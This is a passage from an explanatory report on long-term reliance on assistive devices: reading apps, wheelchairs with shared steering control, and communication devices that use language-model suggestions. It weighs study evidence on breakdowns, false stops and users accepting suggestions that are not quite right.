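| Task | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading post | App | App | App |
| Telling food packets apart | App | App and touch | Touch |
| Reading medicine labels | App, then a neighbour | Electronic tag | Electronic tag |
| Finding doors in new buildings | App, with poor results | Cane | Cane |

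A yes-or-no question would count her as a user on all three dates. A log would show her use falling steeply, which might lead someone to conclude that the app was failing. Looking at each task separately shows that she stopped using the app for one task because touch is faster, for another because an electronic tag is safer, and for a third because the app's directions were poor. Only the third reason is a fault in the app. The table doesn't show whether she reads her post correctly, so a sighted helper should also check a few saved answers each time.

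Memory is more reliable over a week than over several years, but it can still mislead. Petrie and colleagues built a phone app that prompts users of mobility devices seven times a day to report what they were just doing, whether they were using the device and whether they had any problems. Each questionnaire should take at most two minutes. They had only piloted the app, and some phones delayed or blocked the prompts to save power. A few days of such prompts around each date would be enough to check someone's recollections, if she agrees and the prompts work with her screen reader.

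A service that reports results for a group also has to account for the people it could not reach. Suppose it supplied an app to 50 people, reached 40 of them after a year and found that 28 of those 40, or 70%, still used it for at least one of their chosen tasks. The figure for all 50 could be anywhere from 56%, if the other ten had all stopped, to 76%, if they were all still using it. The hearing aid surveys suggest that people who have stopped are less likely to reply, so the true figure is probably below 70%.

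## Wheelchairs: planning for breakdown and for steering the driver did not ask for

A person who still uses a device after a year may have nothing to replace it with. This is clearer with wheelchairs than with hearing aids, because a person whose wheelchair breaks may be unable to leave the house or even get out of bed. Some newer wheelchairs also help to steer, so their drivers may have to deal with unwanted steering as well as breakdowns.

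### How often wheelchairs break

Between 45% and 88% of wheelchair users have a part fail within six months, according to *Older Wheelchair Users Recommend Age-Friendly Design Improvements to a Wheelchair Maintenance App* (Boccardi, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The range comes from two decades of cross-sectional studies, which collect data from each user once. *Community-based wheelchair caster failures call for improvements in quality* (Mhatre, Pearlman and colleagues, 2021) gives a narrower range of 45% to 63%, from three studies of people with spinal cord injuries. Both articles report that about a third of failures harm the user, causing anything from bruises and pain to a hospital stay.

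Some studies found much lower rates. In *Exploratory investigation of the outcomes of wheelchair provision through two service models*, 28.8% of one group in Indonesia had a chair that broke or stopped working properly within three to six months. *The long-term impact of wheelchair delivery on the lives of people*, a study in three countries, recorded breakdowns in six months for only 6 of 76 users of one model, but over 40% of those who could have answered the question did not. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap, since a loose brake is a part failure that many people wouldn't call a breakdown.

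Mhatre and colleagues analysed 6,470 failures of casters, the small front wheels, from a registry of American repair claims. The registry leaves out chairs whose casters never failed, so it can't show how often casters fail, but it can show which users' failures were more often dangerous. A fractured wheel or bent part can tip a person out of the chair, while a worn tyre usually gives some warning. Tilting chairs support people who cannot sit up unaided for long, and fractures and bent parts made up nearly twice as large a share of their caster failures as in light chairs for active users. The people whose failures were more often dangerous are therefore also among those least able to manage in a borrowed chair.

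Repairs can take months. Mhatre and colleagues cite a 2018 audit of one region of the US veterans' health system, in which about 40% of wheelchair repairs took more than a month. One caster repair took 210 days. Some of the 37 users whom Boccardi and colleagues interviewed reported waits of more than six or seven months. A man in *Policy implementation in wheelchair service delivery in a rural South African setting* said a repair could take up to a year, because the only official repair centre was 800 kilometres away.

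### Why people keep using a broken chair

*A Goal-Directed Program for Wheelchair Use for Children and Young People* (Andrews, Kakooza-Mwesige and colleagues, 2023) reports on 32 children with cerebral palsy in rural Uganda who were given wheelchairs by a charity. Before that, their families had carried most of them, and many spent the day lying on the ground. Six to ten months later, 29 of the 31 children with data were using their chairs, although ten of those chairs needed repairs.

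After three years, the researchers located 23 of the children, and 13 still used their chairs. (The abstract gives 11, which appears to be the number who also had data on their goals.) Of the ten who had stopped, only four did so because the chair was broken. Two had outgrown theirs, two were unhappy sitting in it, one had left it at a grandparent's home and one had learned to walk. The researchers inspected 21 chairs and found only eight in good condition, so at least five of the 13 children still using a chair must have had one that needed repair. Their families couldn't afford the repair, or couldn't find parts, tools or anyone to do it.

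A study that counted only continued use would have recorded those five children as successes. Boccardi and colleagues describe a similar situation in El Salvador, where 57% of older users had a part fail within three months and at least 75% rated their chairs unsatisfactory and unsafe. A Kenyan woman in *Perspectives of basic wheelchair users on improving their access to wheelchair services* said thorns punctured her tyres and damaged the wheel rims, and people kept pushing her in the same chair.

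Continued use is therefore poor evidence that a device is reliable or that its user is satisfied, since the alternative may simply be worse. The same applies to AI tools that people use out of necessity.

An assessor can tell these possibilities apart by asking, "What would you do tomorrow morning if the chair didn't work?" If the user has no answer, she needs a breakdown plan, even if she is happy with the chair. The plan should name someone who does repairs, a backup chair she can borrow that supports her properly, and someone who can help her out of bed. She should try the backup chair before she needs it.

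Regular maintenance prevents some of the harm. Boccardi and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 216 manual wheelchair users in which people who received active check-ups had no accidents over 12 months, while the number of accidents in the comparison group did not fall. American insurers generally pay for repairs but not for routine maintenance, according to Mhatre and colleagues, so users often have to do it themselves or go without. *Wheelchair Servicing for Older Adults* (Mhatre, Dumm and colleagues, 2025) studied ten older people in Mexico City. Half had nobody maintaining their chair, and seven had a part fail in 12 months, though none reported being harmed. Chairs that received more maintenance also had more failures. The most likely reason is that people look after a chair more once it starts to have problems, but a sample of ten is too small to confirm this.

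### Tips, collisions and rough ground

Misuse of a standard wheelchair means driving it unsafely or in conditions it wasn't built for, since the chair gives no answer that a user could wrongly accept. *SWADAPT1* (Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues, 2021) summarises the accident research. In one study of 95 users, 54.7% had at least one accident in three years. In most manual-chair accidents, the chair tips over or the user falls out, while most powered-chair accidents are collisions. Powered chairs make up about 10% of wheelchairs but account for 25% of accidents. Of the people affected by wheelchair accidents, 7.6% were bystanders.

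These figures show how dangerous wheelchairs can be, but not how often the driver was at fault. *Understanding Urban Mobility Among Wheelchair Users* (2026), a review, describes a study of people boarding and leaving buses that linked ramps steeper than 9.5 degrees to more incidents. Someone who tips over on such a ramp may have driven badly, but the ramp may also have been too steep for anyone in that chair. The same review reports that many users in Kenya and the Philippines had little or no training and learned by trial and error, which was associated with unsafe manoeuvres.

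Experience may not be enough to correct bad habits. In a Korean survey, *Awareness, utilization, and implementation barriers of the wheelchair skills program and test* (2026), 87% of respondents agreed that even people with ten years' experience may have improper skills. The survey collected opinions and did not test anyone's driving.

Accidents can also lead to underreliance. *Evaluation of power wheelchair driving performance in simulator* (2024) notes that some people use their chairs less because they don't feel safe. Steering assistance could help them, but only if it makes them feel safer.

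### How shared control combines two commands

In one common form of shared control, the chair repeats four steps many times a second:

1. The driver moves the joystick, which gives a direction and a speed.
2. Sensors measure the distance to nearby objects, and a program called a planner works out its own direction and speed.
3. The software combines the two commands.
4. The motors carry out the result, and the cycle starts again.

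The simplest way to combine the commands is a weighted average:

chair's command = a × user + (1 − a) × machine

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the driver has full control, and at 0 the machine does. Suppose a is 0.7, the driver steers 20 degrees left, and the planner steers 10 degrees right to avoid a table. If left is positive, the combined command is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × (−10) = 14 − 3 = 11, so the chair turns 11 degrees left.

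The driver gets little more than half the turn she asked for. If the planner doesn't change its command, she would have to steer about 33 degrees left to get 20. If a were 0.3, the original two commands would turn the chair 1 degree to the right instead of left.

Averaging can also turn two safe commands into a dangerous one. If a pillar stands straight ahead, the driver may steer 20 degrees to the left to avoid it while the planner steers 20 degrees to the right. Either command would work, but averaging them with equal weights sends the chair straight into the pillar. A safe system also needs to check the blended command.

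The CoNav Chair, a research wheelchair from the University of Michigan, has such a check. It blends the path implied by the joystick with the planner's path, then looks for a route that stays close to the blended path and avoids obstacles (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *CoNav Chair*). The more often the driver uses the joystick, the more weight her input gets, so she takes control by steering and gives it back by letting go. The printed formula for this weight, 1 − e^k, where k is the number of joystick signals, must contain a mistake, because it gives negative weights. With a minus sign before the k, the weight would be 0 for no signals, 0.63 for one and 0.86 for two, which fits the description.

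Other chairs intervene only when the driver gets close to an obstacle. The module in SWADAPT1, which attaches to an ordinary powered chair, limits the chair's speed near obstacles and gradually changes its course. The chair stops about 15 centimetres from an obstacle straight ahead. The module follows fixed distance rules, so it is probably not assistive AI, but drivers still have to judge when to rely on it.

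Drivers also need to know what they can override. Letting go of the joystick stops the SWADAPT1 chair at any time, as on a standard chair. A driver can therefore stop a movement she doesn't want, but she can't make one that the module prevents, such as pushing a door open with the footrests. An override can also come too late. Several people who tried the CoNav Chair noticed a delay and pushed the joystick further, and the chair then turned too much.

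### False stops and missed obstacles

An intelligent wheelchair can make a false stop, braking for something that isn't there or that it wouldn't have hit, or it can miss an obstacle. *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (How, Wang and Mihailidis, 2013) describes both faults in earlier chairs. One had a pressure-sensitive skirt that stopped the chair when it touched something. Bumps in the floor could set it off, and it missed objects above the skirt. Another chair's laser passed over low obstacles, which contributed to six collisions in a school.

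False stops can outnumber useful ones. Suppose a driver passes close to objects 200 times a day and is about to hit something on four of those occasions. If the system stops her on three of those four and on 5% of the other 196, she has about 13 stops a day, about ten of them false.

A wheelchair driver can't ignore a false stop the way Wickens and Colcombe's pilots could ignore a false alarm, because the chair has already braked. If she turns the system off, she loses the three useful stops as well. If she can't turn it off, she may avoid doorways and crowded rooms where the chair keeps stopping. A false stop in a corridor is a nuisance, but one on a road crossing could be dangerous.

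A driver who has noticed the system miss several obstacles will keep watching the way ahead, so it saves her little effort. If misses are rare, she may stop watching and be unprepared for the next one. The danger is greatest for things the system was not designed to detect. The SWADAPT1 module responds to objects that stick up from the ground, not to holes or the edge of a kerb. A driver who has seen it stop for walls and chairs might reasonably expect it to stop at a kerb too.

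A wheelchair could indicate why it stopped, so that its driver can distinguish a faulty sensor from an obstacle behind her. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a study of a robot working with people, gives some support for this. After the robot failed to grasp an object, people trusted it more if it showed that it had detected the failure. But more trust is better only if the explanations are correct, and the study did not involve wheelchairs.

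### Trials with and without wheelchair users

Leblong and colleagues tested their module with 23 people in France who drove powered wheelchairs every day. Each drove three circuits several times, sometimes with the module on and sometimes with it off. Neither the drivers nor the therapists counting collisions knew when it was on. On the hardest circuit, which had narrow passages and a moving obstacle, 61% of drivers hit something without assistance and 39% with it. The average number of collisions fell from 2 to 0.65.

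Results varied widely between drivers. Eleven had fewer collisions with assistance on that circuit, seven had the same number and five had more. Each driver made so few runs that chance could explain some of the five increases. Assistance added about five seconds to a three-minute circuit and made no significant difference to satisfaction or mental effort. Drivers didn't know when the module was on, so the trial measured its effect on people driving as usual and can't show whether they would watch less carefully if they knew they had help.

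The CoNav trial compared manual, autonomous and shared driving, but none of its 21 participants had an impairment, and 20 had never driven a wheelchair. They drove about 25 metres along a corridor, past eight whiteboards and two inflatable figures, twice in each mode.

| | Manual | Autonomous | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total collisions | 27 | 158 | 18 |
| Average time | 92.1 s | 72.8 s | 72.5 s |
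| Share of time or inputs under joystick control | 61% | None | 14% |
| Participants who liked it best | 6 | 0 | 15 |

Shared control had the best results and was the participants' favourite, but the difference in collisions between shared and manual driving was not statistically significant. Everyone drove in the same order, with manual first and shared last, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The average times leave out nine runs that ended early after a collision, five of them in shared mode. People who had used a joystick or wheelchair before were more likely to prefer manual control, so experienced wheelchair users may like shared control less than these participants did.

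The autonomous mode was as fast as the shared one but hit far more obstacles. An earlier paper on the design, also called *CoNav Chair* (2025), reports that autonomous navigation sometimes froze at sharp turns or at obstacles in the middle of the corridor.

A 2026 trial by Kille, Panchea and colleagues, *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human–Robot Interaction*, looked more closely at the feeling of control. It analysed data from 18 people, mostly in their twenties, who pushed a powered wheelchair from behind, so their role was closer to a carer's than a driver's. They pushed it through a doorway and across a room without help, with continuous steering help, and with steering help that faded to nothing in the middle of the route, where accuracy mattered less.

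Accuracy at the end of the route was about the same each time. Sense of control averaged 5.69 out of 7 without help, 4.81 with continuous help and 5.48 with fading help. Yet participants rated the overall experience higher with either kind of help than with none. People can evidently enjoy assistance that makes them feel less in control, at least over 15 trips. Novelty may have contributed to the higher ratings, and everyone did the unassisted trips first.

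Other 2026 studies provide even less evidence about wheelchair users' reliance. *Effects of deceleration profiles and driving speed on usability and user perception* (2026) tested braking with 20 able-bodied people in their twenties, who preferred moderate braking and trusted the autonomous chair more after riding in it. Zhang, Mehra and colleagues (2026) used a language model in *SAATT Nav* to predict what pedestrians would do and explain the chair's choices in writing, but ran it only in simulation.

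Users sometimes favour a mode that performs worse. In *Lateral Evasive Maneuver with Shared Control Algorithm*, a car simulator study, the strongest assistance led to the fewest accidents, but drivers preferred an intermediate level. In *Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures* (2026), people liked a prosthetic hand's autonomous mode even though it was less accurate, perhaps because it was new to them and took less work. An assessor therefore has to measure collisions and preference separately.

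### Who should have the final say

The case for more automation is strongest for people who can't drive a standard powered chair safely. How and colleagues report that about 65% of older people in Canadian institutions have cognitive impairments, and that many institutions ban powered chairs for fear of accidents. Without a chair that sometimes overrides their control, these residents may have to wait for someone to push them. How and colleagues tested a chair that stopped before obstacles and gave spoken suggestions for getting round them. Two older adults with cognitive impairments completed the trial. With the system on, they had fewer collisions and found driving less demanding, though they did not finish the course faster. The trial shows that such a chair can help, but two people are too few to estimate how many residents it would suit.

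One reason to give the driver authority over the planner is that she knows what she is trying to do. She may want to stop beside a friend or get close enough to a shelf to reach it, and a planner that treats both as obstacles will steer her away from them. She also bears the consequences if the planner is wrong. *Towards Real-World Applications with an Autonomous Powered Wheelchair* (2026), which tested a self-driving chair only while it was empty, concludes that with a user on board, autonomy should support the driver, not replace her.

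One earlier trial shows why neither argument holds for everyone. How and colleagues describe CARMEN, a wheelchair tested with 18 mostly older people with physical or cognitive disabilities. Some could not finish a household course when the chair only prevented collisions, but all of them finished when it also shared the steering. People with high cognitive ability gained less from the shared steering and may have fought it.

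In *A Comprehensive Review of Smart Wheelchairs*, Leaman and La (2017) base how much the chair should steer on what the driver can do. A person who cannot plan or follow a route benefits most from an autonomous chair, but only if she spends most of her time in the same controlled place. Someone who can do both may be better off with collision avoidance alone. They recommend giving each driver as much control as possible and adding help where she needs it. This seems right, though her needs may change. In one study that How and colleagues describe, three of four children with cerebral palsy learned at least three independent driving skills on a smart wheelchair, and their trainers reduced its assistance as the children improved.

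Drivers who need automation most also have the weakest fallback when it fails. If a sensor fails or the maker stops supporting the software, a skilled driver can switch the assistance off and keep driving. But a resident whose institution allows her to drive only with the assistance on loses her mobility until someone repairs the system, so her breakdown plan has to cover the software as well as the chair's mechanical parts.

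Before a user relies on a wheelchair with driving assistance, she and an assessor should test it on her usual routes with the assistance on and, if she can drive safely without it, with it off. They should count collisions, false stops and the times she had to correct the steering. She should practise stopping the chair and turning the assistance off, and know which hazards it cannot detect. The assessor should check the maker's instructions on kerbs and stairs instead of testing the chair on them with her in it.

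## Communication devices: weighing speed against saying what one means

Someone who speaks through a device can reject a wrong suggestion as easily as a driver can let go of the joystick when a wheelchair steers the wrong way, but then she has to type the sentence herself, and the conversation may have moved on before she finishes. Before language models arrived, people were already giving up augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) devices because they were slow. The models can make these devices much faster, but they also make it tempting to say something slightly different from what one means.

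### Why people give up AAC devices

People usually speak at 125 to 185 words a minute. *Telling tales* (Waller, 2018) gives 8 to 10 words a minute for people who select letters or symbols directly on a device, and 12 to 18 with help from abbreviations and word prediction. People who can only press a single switch may manage one or two. Their device highlights one row of symbols after another until they press the switch, then highlights each symbol in that row until they press it again.

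*A qualitative evidence synthesis of the experiences and perspectives of communicating* (Broomfield, Harrop and colleagues, 2022) combines 19 studies with 204 people who use AAC. One person had been excited to get a first device in grade 7 but couldn't get the words out fast enough for friends, and said, "I am not a slow thinker." Others disliked the device's voice, had hardly any training, or felt that using it meant admitting defeat.

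Waller also cites breakdowns, scarce technical support and having no say in the choice of device. Some systems are fast only after long training. In one, an expert who has learned the sequences can produce any stored word with at most three symbols.

Many users rely on a paper board or on signals for yes and no. A nod takes less than a second and doesn't depend on a battery, so signals are often the better choice with family. They work less well with a stranger who doesn't know them, so a person may reasonably leave a communication device unused at home but need it at the bank.

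Parents and professionals disagree about why children stop using AAC. Yau, Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing and contrasting barriers in augmentative alternative communication use in nonspeaking autism*, interviewed 30 people in Western Australia who supported AAC users, mostly children. All nine parents and carers put the child's willingness among the three biggest barriers, but only three of the ten educators and three of the eleven clinicians did. The professionals tended to think that a child who seems unwilling has the wrong system or is surrounded by people who can't use it.

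Both views have some support. One mother took so long to find words on the device that her child lost patience, and one school kept a boy's tablet in a cupboard in case it got damaged. But another boy used his device for homework and refused to chat with it. Yau and colleagues suggest that professionals mostly see children during structured tasks, where the children do better. The study included no AAC users, so it lacks the children's own accounts. An assessor can watch someone who knows the system well try to chat with the child. If the child joins in, training the people at home will probably help more than trying to persuade the child to use the device.

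In interviews, twelve parents who had rejected or abandoned a communication system for their child said they had not been emotionally ready for it, it meant extra work, the child did not use it to communicate, or they disliked the system itself. The extra work can be more than a family has time to do. *Parents’ Perceptions and Experiences with Their Children’s Use of Augmentative/Alternative Communication* (Berenguer, Martínez and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 19 studies with 297 parents. One parent added up the exercises that therapists had recommended for a girl with cerebral palsy and got more than 27 hours a day. Other families lost the device for weeks during repairs. One boy's school kept taking his device away except for schoolwork, and he then stopped using it at home for anything but homework.

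### Why one estimate is 50% and another is 96%

Yau and colleagues report that 30% to 50% of users abandon or underuse their AAC. They take the range from a 2019 article by Webb and colleagues, and do not say how it was measured or define underuse. Berenguer and colleagues cite a survey of speech-language pathologists in which only 39% of systems stayed in use for more than a year.

The figures are very different for ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement and eventually leaves most people unable to speak. *Communication Support for People with ALS* (Beukelman, Fager and Nordness, 2011) describes a group in Nebraska whose clinics monitored their speech and recommended an AAC assessment in time. In this group, 96% accepted and used the technology, including 6% who put it off at first. Those who refused had dementia or another serious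 illness, such as cancer.

The two figures differ partly because they cover different groups. The 96% covers people who got timely help and agreed to start. The 50% includes people who started and later stopped, people who use their device only a little, and presumably many who got help late. But people with ALS also kept using their devices, for an average of 25 to 31 months depending on where the disease began, and many continued until a few weeks before they died.

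The groups also differ. Most people with ALS have spoken and read for decades, so they have to learn a device but not a language. Waller reports that up to 90% of people with complex communication needs from birth struggle to learn to read and write. ALS also takes away other ways to communicate. In a follow-up of 15 people with eye-tracking devices, about half could control one only with their eyes. A child who can point, and whose parents understand her, has less need of a device at home. An adult with ALS can usually decide for herself whether to use a device, while parents often decide for a child and then do much of the work.

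The Nebraska service was also unusually well organised. A speech-language pathologist with AAC expertise worked in each clinic and measured how fast patients read test sentences aloud. Adults without a disability average 190 words a minute on this test. The clinic referred patients for an assessment when they slowed to 125, because speech usually slows before it becomes hard to understand and may then deteriorate very quickly.

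Before 1996, about 73% of people with ALS accepted the technology when someone recommended it. The disease was the same, so the diagnosis can't explain the rise to 96%. Better devices may explain some of it, and the later figure leaves out people the clinics assessed late. Beukelman and colleagues call for research on how much the type of service matters. The Nebraska result is a good reason to refer people early, but it doesn't predict how many children would keep a device with equally good service.

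### How language models enter AAC

Word prediction is much older than today's language models. Waller recalls therapists and teachers in the 1990s questioning whether the technique was ethical, because it was "putting words into the mouths of children". The objection has more force now because newer programs can suggest a whole reply, while those programs suggested single words.

*Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (Gaines and Vertanen, 2025) uses language models to predict the user's next letter. Some brain-computer interfaces need several signals from the user to select one letter, so a good prediction saves a lot of effort. Most large models work with chunks of words instead of letters, which makes prediction difficult in the middle of a word. After "yeste", a simple method gave the letter R a probability of 0.5%. The paper's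 method restarts the model's prediction from the beginning of the word, which raised the probability to 99.99%. The user still picks every letter, so she has little reason to worry about losing control of her meaning.

Predicting whole words saves more typing, but the user has to look away from her sentence to read the list of suggestions. Gaines and Vertanen cite research showing that word predictions can make typing faster or slower, depending on how the device displays them and how the person types.

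With abbreviation expansion, the user types the first letter of each word and the model predicts the full words from the conversation. This makes typing very quick, but "iwgh" could stand for "I will go home" or "I won't go home". Other systems build a sentence from one or more keywords. Someone who types "doctor Tuesday" may get "I'm seeing the doctor on Tuesday" when she wanted to ask somebody to phone the doctor that day.

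The model can also propose a complete sentence before the user has typed anything. Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *It's Complicated*, call such long predictions "big swing" predictions. They suggest a device could improve these predictions by listening to the conversation or using a camera, but say nobody yet knows whether users or the people around them would want this.

### When suggestions are worth reading

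Suppose a person wants to make a ten-word reply that takes t seconds to type. Reading the suggestions takes r seconds, and the chance that one of them is usable is q. If she reads them first, she always spends r seconds, and she still has to type the reply when none is usable:

average time with suggestions = r + (1 − q)t

This is less than t when

q > r / t

A user who types 15 words a minute needs 40 seconds to type a ten-word reply. If reading a suggested reply takes 5 seconds, suggestions save time on average when more than 12.5% of them are usable. For a user who types 2 words a minute, the same reply takes 300 seconds, and the threshold falls to 1.7%.

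| Typing speed (words a minute) | Time to type ten words | Share of suggestions that must be usable | Time to retype three wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 s | 1.7% | 90 s |
| 5 | 120 s | 4.2% | 36 s |
| 15 | 40 s | 12.5% | 12 s |
| 31 | 19 s | 26% | 6 s |

The formula leaves out the time it takes to select a suggestion. If a switch user needs 30 seconds to select one, her threshold rises only from 1.7% to 1.9%. Reading takes longer if the device shows a new suggestion after every word. At 5 seconds each, reading ten suggestions would take 50 seconds, longer than the person typing 15 words a minute needs to write the whole reply.

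The slowest users therefore gain the most from suggestions, but they are also under the most pressure to accept one that is only close to what they mean. Suppose 1% of suggestions are exactly right and another 10% are close. If the person who types 2 words a minute accepts only the exact ones, reading suggestions slows her by an average of 2 seconds per reply. If she also accepts the close ones unedited, she saves an average of 28 seconds. At 15 words a minute, reading suggestions takes more time than it saves in both cases, so a faster typist has no such reason to accept the close ones.

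Correcting a near miss with three wrong words takes the slower person a minute and a half while everybody waits. Whether the correction is worth the wait depends on what the error would do. "I had a nice weekend" may be close enough to "I had a quiet weekend", but telling a doctor that the pain comes before meals when it comes after them could lead to the wrong treatment.

### A model trained on one man's speech

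Tobias Weinberg, a researcher at Cornell Tech, lost his speech as a teenager and has used AAC for more than a decade. He types on his phone and shows people the screen. In *I, Robot?*, he and his colleagues describe what happened when he trained a model on his own words and used it every day.

From November 2024 to May 2025, he typed what he said face to face into an app, which stored 19,764 messages. The team used them to adapt a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, for about $120. From June to August 2025, the app suggested a continuation of his sentence almost every time he finished a word. He could accept the whole suggestion or only its first few words.

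He accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, or 2.3%. When he did, he took 7.5 words on average, though most often only one and once as many as 55. He took every suggested word in 114 of the 153 cases, but this isn't a measure of how many suggestions were good, because it excludes the messages in which he took nothing.

The team did not count every rejection, since nearly every word he typed would have added one, but they report two bad episodes. While helping a friend fix some computer code, he rejected 738 suggestions and accepted two, which gave him five words in total. During more than two hours at an airport, where he was late for a flight, he rejected all 130 suggestions.

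The model did best when he talked about his research. During one visit to a technology company, it supplied 74 words. It also handled his switches between English and Argentine Spanish, and in one message he typed only 8 of the 25 words. He once delayed a reply on the subway until his phone had a signal, because he knew the model would summarise his work well. Another time, he accepted the model's ending to a sentence, which was accurate but not what he had set out to say.

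His messages averaged 41.7 words a minute with suggestions and 31.4 without, but both speeds varied widely, and he may have accepted suggestions mostly on topics where he had a lot to say. Across all his messages, he accepted an average of about 0.17 suggested words per message. Typing them would take him a third of a second, so studying a suggestion for every message would not have been worthwhile. Someone who types 2 words a minute would need about 5 seconds to type the same 0.17 words, so one 5-second look per message would save about as much time as it took.

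Being recorded changed how he spoke. Within two weeks he was swearing less, gossiping less with the doorman and holding back dark jokes, partly because he didn't want the model to learn them. When he wanted to complain about a neighbour, he used his phone's ordinary notes app instead. Before training, the team also removed messages he did not want to disclose, and an automatic filter removed 269 that it classed as offensive. The team therefore trained the model on messages that were more polite than his usual speech. He did not trust the model to swear at the right moment.

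It also suggested private details at the wrong time. When he began telling someone his family history, it filled in correct details that he had mentioned only once or twice in seven months. Its suggestions included his religious background while he was introducing himself to academics. The model received only the message he was typing, so it had no information about who was with him. People often read his screen as he types, so they could see suggestions he had not accepted.

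He rated his control over how the app represented his voice at 3.94 out of 5 on average, and the helpfulness of the suggestions at 3.61. These ratings come from one man, who helped design the system around his own habits. He reads easily, uses a full on-screen keyboard and types about twice as fast as most AAC users. The team also didn't measure how tiring it was to read the suggestions. His experience shows that self-censorship and leaks can happen, but not how common they would be. His low acceptance rate is an especially poor guide to how often a switch user would accept suggestions, since a switch user has far more to gain from each one.

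### Accepting an error one can see

Unlike a blind person who hears a wrong description, an AAC user who can read sees that the sentence is wrong. She may say it anyway because correcting it would take too long. This is still overreliance, but she has not necessarily trusted the device too much.

Giving up some control over wording for speed is sometimes the right decision. Weinberg, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *One Does Not Simply 'Mm-hmm'*, write that AAC users mostly put control over their words first. But an earlier study by some of the same researchers found that users would give up some control to make a funny remark before the conversation moved on. Listeners also tend to see an AAC user as less capable or less interested when the device lags behind the conversation. Still, some users in the earlier study worried that the AI's words would be less authentic or change how they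 saw themselves.

Frisch and colleagues expect people to accept longer predictions as they get tired, and suggest that devices could offer more of them then. This could help someone with ALS keep talking in the evening. But it would also give her the longest suggestions when she has the least energy to correct them. Nobody has tested the idea with AAC users.

Such a user needs an easier way to correct the sentence. Telling her to be more sceptical would not help, because she already knows it is wrong. She could accept only the first part of a suggestion, as Weinberg's app allows, or press a button that says "That's not quite what I mean, please wait" to keep her turn while she types.

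A user who cannot read may not know what a generated sentence says until the device speaks it aloud, when everyone else hears it too. If she understands speech, the device could first play the sentence to her through an earphone. Otherwise, short messages that she has chosen and practised are safer than generated ones.

### Listeners who wonder who is speaking

Listeners may give the machine credit for a message even when the suggestion says exactly what the user means. After Weinberg started using the new app, a friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." Weinberg had accepted suggestions in about one message in 43, so the friend was also doubting many messages that Weinberg had written entirely himself.

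Listeners can also make the opposite mistake. Some people who read Weinberg's screen mistook a suggestion for his own words before he had decided whether to use it. Hiding the screen would prevent this, but people follow him faster when they can read along. A private preview that disappears before he turns the phone round might work as a compromise.

Doubts about who wrote a message could do harm when a user refuses treatment or makes a complaint, because they give anyone who dislikes the message an excuse to ignore it. Listeners should check with the user, not with a relative or the device's log. The user can answer a yes-or-no question such as "Do you want to stop the treatment?" with a nod, which takes a second and doesn't require any AI.

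*Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with the voice. A supplier's update altered the AI-generated voice Weinberg had carefully refined, so that its accent sometimes changed mid-sentence.

### Measuring what the user meant

Words per minute is the usual measure of an AAC device, but it also counts words in sentences the user did not mean. Suppose one device produces 6 words a minute, 95% of them in sentences that say what the user meant, and another produces 10, with 70% in such sentences. The second device produces more of what she wanted to say (7 words a minute against 5.7), but also ten times as much that she did not mean (3 against 0.3). She may prefer the second device for chatting with friends but refuse to use it at the doctor's.

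Frisch and colleagues propose several ways to measure whether a message conveys what the user meant, alongside speed. Researchers could use a language model to judge whether a prediction keeps the meaning of a target sentence, even if the wording differs. They could record when users correct a suggestion and when they settle for one that is close enough. They could give users a task, such as asking for something specific, and see whether the listener understands. For everyday use, people could review their own logs and rate how accurate each AI-assisted message was and how much control they had over it.

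Each method has a weakness. Using the language model requires a record of what the user intended, and no such record exists outside the laboratory. Counting corrections makes the slowest users look the most satisfied, because corrections take them the longest and so they make the fewest. Checking whether a listener understood a request can miss that it was ruder than the user would have wanted. Reviewing the log is the best of these for a single user, but she has to agree to be recorded, and Weinberg's experience suggests that recording may change what she says.

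After a week, an assessor can pick 20 messages in which the user accepted a suggestion, including some that mattered, and ask about each, "Is this what you would have said if you had had time?" The user can point to "yes", "close enough" or "no", so even someone who types 2 words a minute can finish in one visit. If most of the "no" answers concern messages from medical appointments, the user could write what to say at appointments beforehand and keep the suggestions for conversation.

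## Keeping reliance safe after adoption: training, follow-up, updates and withdrawn products

A review after one week shows how well a new device suits its user. Over the following year, the user's condition may change, their habits will settle, and the maker may alter or withdraw the software. Petrie and colleagues cite Scherer and Galvin's warning that people often end up with an unsuitable device because of the myth that one assessment is enough.

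### Matching the device to the person

The psychologist Marcia Scherer developed the Matching Person and Technology model as a guide to choosing a device. According to *Matching gerontechnologies to independent-living seniors’ individual needs*, it came out of grounded theory research, in which researchers build a theory from what they observe instead of testing an existing one. *Psychosocial Consequences of Spinal Cord Injury* lists what an assessor considers: the setting in which the person will use the device, their personality and temperament, and the device's features. For a blind man choosing a description app, the assessor might ask whether he would have to dictate questions in a shared office and whether one wrong answer would discourage him from using it. The assessor would also check that his screen reader can reach the app's controls.

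*How Loan Bank of Assistive Technology Impacts on Life of Persons* offers some evidence for the model. Among people with ALS or other neuromuscular diseases who had borrowed devices from a charity, those with better match scores reported that the device did more for their adaptability. The standardised coefficient was 0.59, so a person one standard deviation higher on the match score was about 0.59 standard deviations higher on adaptability. The match score alone accounted for 57% of the variation in the device's effect on self-esteem.

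These are strong associations, but both scores come from questionnaires about the same device, and someone who likes her device will probably rate it highly on both. To find out whether the matching process helps, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to a full assessment and others to the usual service. *Assessment and counseling to get the best efficiency and effectiveness* (Pousada García, Groba Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) sets out a plan for assessing and monitoring users of AI and robotic devices but reports no results. The model is a sensible checklist, but the loan bank study does not show that using it prevents abandonment.

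### Training and follow-up visits

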